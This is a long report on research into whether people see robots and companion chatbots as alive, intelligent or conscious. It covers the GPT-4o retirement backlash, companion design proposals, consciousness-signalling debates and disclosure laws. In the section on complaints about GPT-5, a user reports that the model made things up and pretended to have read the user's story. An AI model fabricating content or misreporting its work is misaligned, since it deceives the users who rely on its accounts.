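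Other researchers have found that children separate biological life from mental life. In *Robots and Rodents* (2007), Jennifer Jipson and Susan Gelman asked young children and adults about a robotic dog, among other things. Children tended to deny that the robot had biological properties, such as growing, but many said it had psychological ones, such as being able to think. Sandra Okita and Daniel Schwartz, in *Young Children's Understanding of Animacy and Entertainment Robots* (2006), found that children revise such beliefs piecemeal, so a child may decide that a robot doesn't need food but still believe that it has feelings.

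### Intelligent but not alive

Robovie, a humanoid robot, is a clearer example of a machine that children judged intelligent without judging it alive. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 90 children spend about 15 minutes with the robot, which showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game with them and asked for a hug. An experimenter then interrupted the game and put Robovie in a closet while it protested that it was scared of the dark. A hidden operator controlled everything the robot did, but 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that a person was controlling it.

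In interviews afterwards, 79% of the children said Robovie was intelligent, and 60% said it had feelings. When the researchers asked whether it was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% put it somewhere in between or said it fitted neither category. One child called it "half living, half not". At least 27% of the children called Robovie intelligent but said it was not alive, since 79% and 48% add up to 127%. Likewise, at least 46% said it had feelings but did not call it a living being. At least among children, then, attributing feelings to a machine is a poor indicator of considering it alive.

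| Share of children who said yes | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Robovie intelligent? | 93% | 73% | 70% |
| Does Robovie have feelings? | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Can Robovie be your friend? | 83% | 87% | 60% |

The 15-year-olds were almost as likely as the 12-year-olds to call Robovie intelligent but much less likely to think it had feelings. This suggests that teenagers start to doubt a robot's feelings before they doubt its intelligence, although each age group had only 30 children and the researchers did not test this difference.

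Kahn and colleagues suggest that future robots may form a new category, neither living nor non-living. A 2013 KNKX radio report on related research in Washington State was titled *'Sort of' alive*. If people think this way, the Godspeed item dead/alive won't show it. A child who considers Robovie half alive and a child who thinks the word doesn't apply to robots might both choose 3 out of 5. The children's answers could also have other explanations. They had just heard a robot plead for itself, and some may have been unsure.

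### Robots that offer warmth

Paro, a robotic baby seal for people in care, moves and makes sounds when stroked but can't hold a conversation. Wendy Moyle and colleagues tested it with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes (*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, 2017). They randomly assigned each home to one of three conditions for ten weeks: short regular sessions with Paro, sessions with a Paro whose robotic features were switched off, or usual care. This is a much stronger design than a collection of owners' stories.

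Residents with the working Paro looked at it and talked to it more than residents with the switched-off one did. The working robot also did better than usual care on some measures of pleasure and agitation, but it did better than the switched-off seal only on engagement. Movement and sound evidently attracted attention, while much of the comfort may have come from having something soft to hold. The trial was about symptoms, so it can't show whether Paro seemed alive to residents.

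LOVOT, a wheeled robot with a warm body, and Moflin, a furry robot small enough to hold in the hands, bring the same idea into private homes. Neither talks, so people don't keep them for conversation. But buying one doesn't show whether the owner thinks of it as nearly alive or as an expensive toy, and short tests don't settle this either. MOFU's swelling made it seem more alive in a 20-second video, but an owner who saw the same movement every day for a month might begin to notice the mechanism.

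People don't always lose interest in a robot as the novelty fades. *Living with a robot at home*, which covers studies of assistive robots in Canada and the United States, reports that people were often uncertain at first and later used the robots more actively and in more personal ways. One Canadian resident was sad when the robot went, saying, "I have a friend and he left." But this resident had liked seeing people through the robot, so some of the sadness may have been about losing video visits. Another resident used the robot for visits with family but didn't expect to miss it, because there was a phone next to the bed. Interviews like these show that attachment varies, but they can't separate the appeal of the robot from the appeal of what people did with it.

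### Long-term users of companion chatbots

Unlike a robot pet, a chatbot can't be stroked, so any bond with it must come mostly from conversation. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) summarises two studies in which Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 users of the companion app Replika and later followed 25 users for 12 weeks. Relationships generally formed gradually, although people differed greatly in how much they disclosed. Users saw the chatbot as accepting, understanding and non-judgmental, which was important to how the relationships developed. Understanding depends partly on intelligence, but a person could find a chatbot accepting without considering it brilliant or alive.

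People can apparently become attached to a companion without believing it has an inner life. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a study of Reddit posts about Replika and interviews with 21 users. Two of the study's four main themes were that AI friends lack sentience and that they can become addictive. These themes describe the group as a whole, so the people who denied sentience were not necessarily the ones who found the app hard to give up. Still, people who used Replika as a friend evidently often denied that it was sentient.

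Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, reports that a man called Rob had been in a relationship with an AI character named Lani for 18 months. Rob is a software engineer who wrote the platform Lani runs on, which uses several language models at once, so he almost certainly understood how it works. This is only one case, and the article does not establish whether he considers Lani alive, but it shows that a person can understand in detail how a system works and still form a romantic attachment to it.

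Seeing AI as alive or humanlike may still affect what attachment to it leads to. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes Shupeng Heng and Ziwan Zhang's survey of conversational AI users, which included the statement "I think AI is alive". People who worried more about rejection in human relationships reported stronger emotional attachment to AI and more problematic use of it, particularly if they tended to see AI as humanlike. Because the survey was done at one point in time, it can't show whether seeing AI as humanlike came before or after the problematic use.

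Users' beliefs also shape how they respond to losing a companion. Jaime Banks, who later ran the first-encounter experiment with Jackie, studied people whose companions disappeared when the app Soulmate shut down. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises the results. Users described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. Some thought of their companion as a persona that could move elsewhere and tried to recreate it on another service. Others thought it existed only in that app and grieved as if it had died. Wu notes that some of the talk of death was metaphorical. People also mourn a demolished childhood home without ever having believed it was alive.

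### Whether the bond is attachment

"Attachment" has a stricter meaning in psychology than in ordinary speech. A person attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and is distressed by separation. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2026 review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied these four criteria to 12 original studies on robots and chatbots. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not show attachment in the strict sense or a distinct behavioural addiction.

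The review has its own weaknesses. The records of the original literature search were lost, so the researchers rechecked every study and don't present the set as complete. Two of the 12 studies had not been peer reviewed. The review interprets the studies instead of pooling their results, so it can't estimate how common any kind of bond is. Its main finding is a gap in the evidence, which later studies could fill. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, another review, similarly finds that the evidence on emotional dependency does not establish a clinical disorder.

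The review also separates attachment from anthropomorphism. Someone who turns to a chatbot on every bad night meets one of the four tests of attachment, whatever they believe about its nature. Strong feelings in what users write about a companion agent are therefore not a measure of how lifelike it seems to them.

### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default since May 2024. The company presented GPT-5 as more capable and had designed it to flatter less. Many users liked it, but others objected at once and organised under the hashtag #keep4o. Lin (2025) recounts in *Your 5 is Not My 4o* that critics called the new model "mechanical" and "rigid", and that one told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "GPT-5 is smarter. But colder." Lai quotes another user who wrote, "I don't care if your new model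 is smarter."

The day after the launch, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return (Roth, 2025, *OpenAI brings back ChatGPT 4o after users miss parasocial relationship with it*). OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers and, later that month, said it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*). Altman admitted in a post that he had underestimated how much people valued things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (quoted in Teluguz, *OpenAI Revamps GPT-5 Tone, Brings Back GPT-4o After User Backlash*).

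The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its reasons were that newer models offered more control over warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. The percentage understates the model's appeal because people with free accounts could not select it. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

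The complaints about GPT-5 are not a clear case of a model seeming smarter but less alive. "Colder" is a complaint about warmth, although "mechanical" is close to lifelikeness and appears on the Godspeed animacy scale. Many critics also denied that GPT-5 was smarter, and for users who found it both colder and less able, the two impressions fell together. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about model releases, paraphrases a user who found GPT-4o a sharp critic of fiction, while GPT-5 made things up twice in one session and pretended to have read the user's story. Another user compared GPT-5 to "a Stepford version of what it used to be", after the novel in which docile robots replace wives. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models and Its Impact* (2025) also includes complaints that the new model struggled with reasoning.

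### Counting the posts

Three analyses suggest how common each complaint was. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers read all of them. About 27% expressed a personal bond with GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The posts came from only 381 accounts.

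Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its responses, and another 29% argued from users' rights. The style and quality category combines naturalness and empathy with understanding of context, so its total doesn't show how many people found the model lifelike and how many found it intelligent.

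Some of the anger was about losing a choice. Lai found that posts mentioning lost choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% compared with 15%). They were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief and friendship, so resentment at the forced change probably doesn't explain the grief. But the researchers detected both with lists of phrases, which missed many relevant posts.

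A hashtag for saving GPT-4o attracts people who want to save it, so neither collection can show what users in general thought. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing posts before and after a change. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika, covering the 30 days before and the 30 days after a major update to each. The Replika update, in February 2023, abruptly removed erotic roleplay.

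| Forum | Negative posts before the update | Negative posts after |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% |

On both forums, users described a chatbot that felt "gone" or had become "someone else". The increase was larger for Replika, although its update removed a form of intimacy and did not replace a weaker model with a stronger one. That suggests people can feel they have lost a companion when its manner changes, even if its intelligence is not in question. The comparison is limited because different people may have posted before and after the changes. De Freitas also notes that Reddit users are more likely than others to be heavy users, and he expects them to react more strongly than the average person.

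People also sometimes use the language of grief figuratively. Five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for Claude 3, a retired model from the AI company Anthropic. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that it ended with a "necromantic resurrection ritual". The mourners may have sincerely missed the model, but presumably few expected the ritual to revive it.

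### Whether the new model was really colder

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tried to test the complaint by measuring the models' replies. They ran 14 scripted conversations, on topics like grief and panic attacks, five times each with GPT-4o and two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated system scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Empathy averaged 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, and the differences among the three models were not significant. The newer models were better at detecting a crisis but gave riskier advice.

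The researchers conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy. Their experiment differs too much from the users' experience to establish this. It did not include the full GPT-5, and the scoring system is the researchers' own product. They also instructed every model to "be warm", which could have removed the difference that people noticed. The average empathy scores were all near the top of the scale, where differences are hard to detect.

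A better test would ask long-term users to compare both models' replies to the same messages, without naming the models, and rate how intelligent, warm and alive each reply seemed. If GPT-4o's replies still seemed more alive, its style would be part of the explanation. If the users could not tell the models apart, their sense of loss would have more to do with the shared history, or with knowing that the old model was gone.

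## What the difference means for designing companion agents

Some users found GPT-5 smarter than GPT-4o but complained that it was colder, so a more capable system isn't always a better companion. Designers of a companion agent have to decide how alive it should seem as well as how capable it should be. They can make a capable agent more lifelike, leave it plainly machine-like, or give a less capable agent a lively manner. Most of the relevant evidence is about first impressions, so it may not show how people will respond to a companion they keep for years.

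### Making a capable agent more lifelike

A chatbot can be very capable and still be dull company. It waits for a message, answers once, takes about the same time over every answer and shows no sign of having existed in between. Cochinescu (2026), in *Perceived AGI*, argues that this behaviour makes language models seem flat, and that greater intelligence would not cure it. Cochinescu wants to raise "perceived mind", meaning how much of an inner life users see in the agent. Perceived mind isn't quite lifelikeness, but the claim is similar, because it treats seeming to be someone as separate from seeming clever. The framework names four qualities that current chatbots lack:

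- *Time*: the agent has a daily rhythm of its own and seems to go on existing between conversations.
- *Truth*: it admits doubts and mistakes, and revises what it has said.
- *Entropy*: it varies what it says while keeping a recognisable character.
- *Love*: it is partial to one user instead of being equally helpful to everyone.

A quality counts only if a designer can add or remove it without changing the underlying model. Knowing more facts fails this test, but saying "I'm not sure" passes, because a designer can add or remove expressions of doubt without changing the model's accuracy.

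Users see these qualities only through what the agent does. Cochinescu concentrates on initiative, which means acting without a prompt, and on cadence, the shape and timing of the agent's turns. Researchers could already test two of the framework's six predictions:

- An agent that sometimes writes first will get higher ratings for perceived mind than an otherwise identical agent that only answers.
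- An agent that varies its timing, for example by splitting a reply in two or adding an afterthought, will get higher ratings than one that always sends a single reply, even if the content is the same.

Cochinescu reports no data from human participants. Anima Felix, a companion app that Cochinescu runs, already sends unprompted messages and double replies, but the paper includes no comparison to show whether they have any effect. In an earlier study of initiative, characters in a virtual world were no more believable when they acted on their own motives. Cochinescu replies that people only watched those characters, whereas a companion writes to its user personally. This is plausible but untested. A varied delay can seem more human than an instant reply, but if it is too long, users will just think the system is slow.

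An agent that admits it may be wrong could seem more alive but less competent, which would be the most convincing kind of evidence that the two judgments can change separately. But it might also seem more sensible, which could raise its intelligence score because "sensible" is an item on the Godspeed intelligence scale.

### A message after the interview

Suppose a user tells her companion agent on Monday that she has a job interview on Thursday. Two versions of the agent run on the same language model and store the same note. One asks her, "How did the interview go?" when she next opens the app. The other sends her the same question on Thursday evening. The versions differ only in who starts the conversation and when.

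If Cochinescu is right, the version that writes first should seem to have more of a mind, because it is hard to explain a message that nobody asked for without imagining something that wanted to send it. Lifelikeness should rise for a similar reason. A dot that changes course by itself looks alive, and an unprompted message may be the nearest a chatbot can come to moving by itself. Perceived intelligence should hardly change, since both versions remember the interview and ask the same question. Other results are possible:

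| Perceived intelligence | Lifelikeness | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | Higher | Users take initiative as a sign of life but not of ability |
| Higher | Higher | The timing also seemed clever, or users liked the attention |
| About the same | About the same | Users assumed that the company had scheduled the message, or never forgot that the agent was a machine |
| Lower | Lower | The message annoyed people |

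Researchers would need to see whether "alive" and "lifelike" rose, since an agent that writes first is more interactive by definition.

They should also avoid adjusting users' ratings for the length of their conversations. Users who receive follow-ups will probably talk to the agent more, and if follow-ups make the agent seem alive partly by starting more conversations, the adjustment will remove some of the effect. Cochinescu therefore proposes comparing everyone in one group with everyone in the other, however much they talked.

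Techniques like these may work best on lonely people, and a message that brings a user back to the app also serves the company. As a safeguard, Cochinescu proposes that designers abandon any effect that disappears when users learn how it works. In the interview example, researchers could explain the scheduling to half the users of each version and see whether the follow-up still made the agent seem more alive. This safeguard would catch tricks that depend on ignorance, but other techniques can harm people who understand them, just as gamblers lose money on slot machines even when they know how the machines work. Users should also be able to limit unprompted messages or switch them off.

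Designers who add a realistic face or body instead of changing message timing run a different risk, because a nearly human appearance can seem eerie.

### Leaving it plainly a machine

People who want to talk with a chatbot may not want it to imitate a person. Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’* describes a study from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, published as *Factors influencing older adults' intention to use social chatbots*. In the study, 140 people aged 60 to 89 each had a single session with Ami Chat, a chatbot that uses a language model and speaks aloud. They then said whether they intended to use a social chatbot in daily life.

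Participants were keenest to use Ami Chat when they felt confident using it, when it seemed authentic (genuine and responsive), and when the conversation felt close and reciprocal. Practical factors, such as ease of use and health, explained 26% of the variation in their intention to use it. Human likeness, authenticity and closeness explained another 27%. When the researchers controlled for closeness, people who found the chatbot more human-like were less inclined to use it.

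Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) leaves out the condition about closeness, which makes a large difference. Suppose that human likeness correlates 0.3 with intention to use and 0.7 with closeness, and that closeness correlates 0.6 with intention. With closeness held constant, the standardised effect of human likeness is

(0.3 − 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ −0.24

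These correlations are invented, but they show that the effect can be negative even if people who find a chatbot more human-like are generally more eager to use it. In that case, removing its human features might also remove the closeness that attracted people to it.

The study also didn't compare a human-like chatbot with a plainer one. Everyone met the same Ami Chat, which appeared as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman and used colloquial phrases. The study measured intentions, which may not match what people do at home.

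Sou, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, found a similar link among 32 people. Each additional standard deviation of perceived human likeness was associated with an intention to use the chatbot that was 0.65 standard deviations lower. But the study came from the same laboratory and used the same chatbot, so it adds little independent support. By contrast, *Why should I use social chatbots?* reports that potential users had a slightly stronger intention to use a social chatbot when it had a human-like appearance and name.

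The Singapore researchers advise developers to build chatbots that remember past conversations and adapt to the user but remain clearly recognisable as chatbots. This resembles a common rule in robot design, that a machine's appearance should match its ability. A realistic adult face encourages people to expect adult understanding, and they may be disappointed when the machine can't see what they are pointing at. The rule is harder to apply to a language model because its abilities can be uneven. It may hold more information about tax law than any person does and still mishear its user's name.

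A plain design may lose some warmth, but perhaps not much. In the experiment with the AI counsellor Cure, students felt about as close to a faceless robotic device that recounted someone else's pain as to a human-looking counsellor that claimed the pain as its own.

### Modest ability and a lively manner

A robotic pet does very little, but it moves, makes sounds and responds to touch. People also expect little of it, which is a major advantage. They don't expect a furry robot to know about medicines, so they are unlikely to follow bad advice from it, and they are unlikely to compare an animal's body with a human one.

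The evidence that such robots help people is modest. The Temasek Foundation reports that the wheeled robot LOVOT improved the well-being of older people and of children with high support needs in Singapore, and reduced the burden on their caregivers. This report comes from the foundation's own announcement, so it deserves less weight than the large Australian trial of the robot seal Paro. In that trial, the working seal did better than a switched-off one only at engaging residents.

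A robot like this also can't discuss a bereavement or notice that its owner has stopped making sense. Its charm may lead people to care about it more than they should. For example, someone with dementia might worry all night about whether the robot seal is cold.

### Whether an agent should seem conscious

In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose that an artificial system should evoke emotional reactions that suit its capacities and moral status. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a cat does. People "overshoot" when they react to a system as if it mattered more than it does. In one of the paper's examples, a parent wants to buy luxury features for a chatbot with money that a child needs for emergency dental care.

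People can also care too little about a system. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine one with all the interests of an adult human, housed in a bland box with a text screen. It longs to live, but it can only display "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N". Users might find it easy to press Y even if they knew that the system was a person.

The proposal makes an exception for fiction and role-play, so a user may mourn a companion as they would a character in a film if their ordinary attitudes return afterwards. If a system probably has agency, which here means the ability to act on its own desires, but probably can't feel, Schwitzgebel and Sebo would also like its design to suggest agency without sentience. Designers might then deliberately make a system seem smart without seeming alive. This may be difficult, because people who read about the imaginary assistant Corion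 tended to infer feelings from autonomy unless the description covered both. The design may therefore need to make clear what the system lacks.

Freire and colleagues object that the policy presupposes that people can assess a system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo answer part of this objection. They say that where experts disagree, a chatbot could explain the disagreement when users ask about its status, and that systems more likely to have moral standing could have more features such as faces and voices. But designers would still need to estimate roughly how likely a system is to have moral standing, and there is no agreed way to do that.

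Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants developers to keep signs of consciousness out of AI altogether. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Suleyman (2025) notes that people infer consciousness in others from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. He argues that developers could soon combine fluent language, empathy, long memory and apparent goals in a system that seems conscious but is not. He expects some people to believe it is conscious and campaign for its rights, and others to find it very hard to prove them wrong. He expects this to cause more delusion and dependence, a bitter new political division, and less attention to the welfare of humans and animals.

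In the essay quoted by Willison (2025), Suleyman recommends building AI that "maximizes utility while minimizing markers of consciousness". He suggests interruptions that remind users of the system's limits and show that it isn't a single continuous person. Cochinescu recommends nearly the opposite, an agent that seems to persist between conversations. Suleyman's rule is also hard to follow. A companion that forgot its user every evening would seem less conscious but would be a worse companion, because, as the essay acknowledges, memory and autonomy make an agent more useful and also make it seem more conscious.

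In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) states flatly that AIs are not conscious and argues that a very capable system that believed it was conscious and had rights might be impossible to contain. He also criticises Anthropic for training its model Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as uncertain. However, Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reports that Suleyman would consider rights for AI models if there were evidence that they were conscious.

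OpenAI's approach in 2025 was less absolute. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang (2025), who led the company's work on model behaviour, distinguished "ontological consciousness", whether a model is actually conscious, from "perceived consciousness", how conscious it seems to people. Jang didn't think science could settle the first without clear tests. OpenAI gave priority to the second because it affects users directly and social scientists can study it. Comsa (2026) similarly argues that nobody can currently answer directly whether AI is conscious, but researchers can make progress on how people perceive it.

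Joanne Jang wanted ChatGPT to be warm without implying that it had an inner life. It could say "I'm doing well" as small talk, but it should not have a fictional backstory or a fear of death. If users asked whether it was conscious, it should explain that the question had no agreed answer. At the time, OpenAI's models often just said no, which Jang said did not follow the company's guidance.

Flatly denying that an AI is conscious could also mislead people. Clancy (2026) points out that people might fail to recognise a conscious AI, besides making the more familiar error of seeing consciousness where there is none. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) says that confident dismissals are misleading and treat the public as unable to cope with uncertainty. Schwitzgebel and Sebo say that it is arguably a kind of deception for a company to play down accurate signs of moral status to prevent harm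 to users.

The objection applies to some ways of making a system seem less conscious but not to others. A company hides nothing by not giving its chatbot an invented childhood. But a chatbot trained to deny all feelings will deny them whether or not it has any, so its answers aren't evidence. Training a chatbot to claim feelings creates the same problem. If a chatbot gives Joanne Jang's preferred answer, that the matter is unsettled, it at least doesn't claim more than anyone knows.

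### Reminders that the user is talking to an AI

Some governments require companion services to tell users that they are talking to an AI. A New York law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person might otherwise take the chatbot for a human. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is an AI and suggest a break. China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that would require a similar notice, as well as a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

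Banks and Li doubt that repeated reminders achieve much. Participants in their experiment with the companion Jackie were already sceptical of it, so a reminder would have had little to correct. They also think reminders could do harm by interrupting people who are getting real support and by contradicting their experience. They suggest it might be better to leave open the question of whether an AI has a mind.

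Their experiment offers only weak support for this. It included no reminders, and nearly all the participants were new to AI companions, whereas the rules on repeated notices concern people who talk to one for hours. The description of Jackie as having no mind also went further than the American notices, which say only that the chatbot is artificial or not human.

Reminders may also change little because a user can accept that a companion is an AI and still feel that it is someone. Schwitzgebel and Sebo give the example of an expressive machine labeled "I am not sentient", which a user might believe without feeling any differently. Rob, the engineer who formed a relationship with an AI character on a platform he had written himself, already knew it was an AI. Researchers could test the effect of reminders by switching them on for a random half of a service's regular users, then comparing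 the two groups' beliefs, moods and hours of use.

### A companion chatbot and loneliness

Making a companion more lifelike would be easier to justify if companions reduced loneliness, but a trial at the University of British Columbia found no sign that its chatbot did. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Some chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers designed as an ideal supportive friend. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

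Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did, but students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal.

Sam's replies showed more empathy than the human partners' messages did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to the chatbot. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. A simpler possible explanation is that a fellow student, unlike Sam, might become a friend on campus.

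If Li is right, an agent that seemed alive enough to need care might succeed where Sam failed. Owners of robotic pets do look after them. But the trial tested only one chatbot against the other activities, so it can't show whether a more lifelike one would have done better. An agent that pretended to need comforting would also be a clear case of the overshooting Schwitzgebel and Sebo warn about. The students had plenty of people around them, so the researchers think a companion might still help someone more isolated, such as an elderly person.

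### Evaluating a companion agent

Developers who test a companion should report perceived intelligence and lifelikeness separately, with the average for every item. A single score for "humanness" or "engagement" could rise because the agent seemed cleverer, more alive or just more pleasant. Asking about likeability, eeriness and the capacity to feel would help to distinguish these possibilities. Publishing how many people chose each answer also helps, because a low average can hide a minority who firmly believe the agent is alive.

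Ratings are most informative when they compare two versions of one system that differ in a single feature. A claim that the feature affects one rating more than the other needs its own test, which can take more people than detecting the larger effect alone. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two effects at the usual threshold of 0.05, the number needed in each group is roughly

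n = 2 × 2.8² × 2(1 − r) / D²

where r is the correlation between the two ratings and D is the difference between the effects in standard deviations. Suppose that an unprompted follow-up raises lifelikeness by 0.4 standard deviations and perceived intelligence by 0.1, so that D is 0.3. If r is 0.55, about what Bartneck and colleagues found in Kyoto, each version needs about 157 users. Detecting the rise in lifelikeness alone would take about 98 per version.

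People's behaviour with an agent can reveal things they don't report in a questionnaire. Researchers could record whether users answer its unprompted messages, turn them off, or keep using the agent after the study no longer requires it. After the UBC trial, students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the trial's daily routine, followed by those with the chatbot, Sam, and then those with the journal, though Sam had done no more than the journal for students' loneliness. Behaviour can't replace ratings, however, because the time people took to switch off a begging robot had no clear relation to how alive they said it seemed, and heavy use of a companion may be a sign of comfort or of dependence.

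Developers should repeat the ratings after several weeks, when the novelty has worn off and users have seen the agent make mistakes. They need to compare each person's later rating with that person's first one, because unimpressed users tend to leave. Suppose 100 people try a companion, and 60 of them rate its lifelikeness at 3.7 on average while the other 40 rate it at 2.0, for an overall average of about 3.0. If the 40 stop using it and the 60 don't change their minds, the average a month later will be 3.7, and the companion will appear to have become more lifelike.
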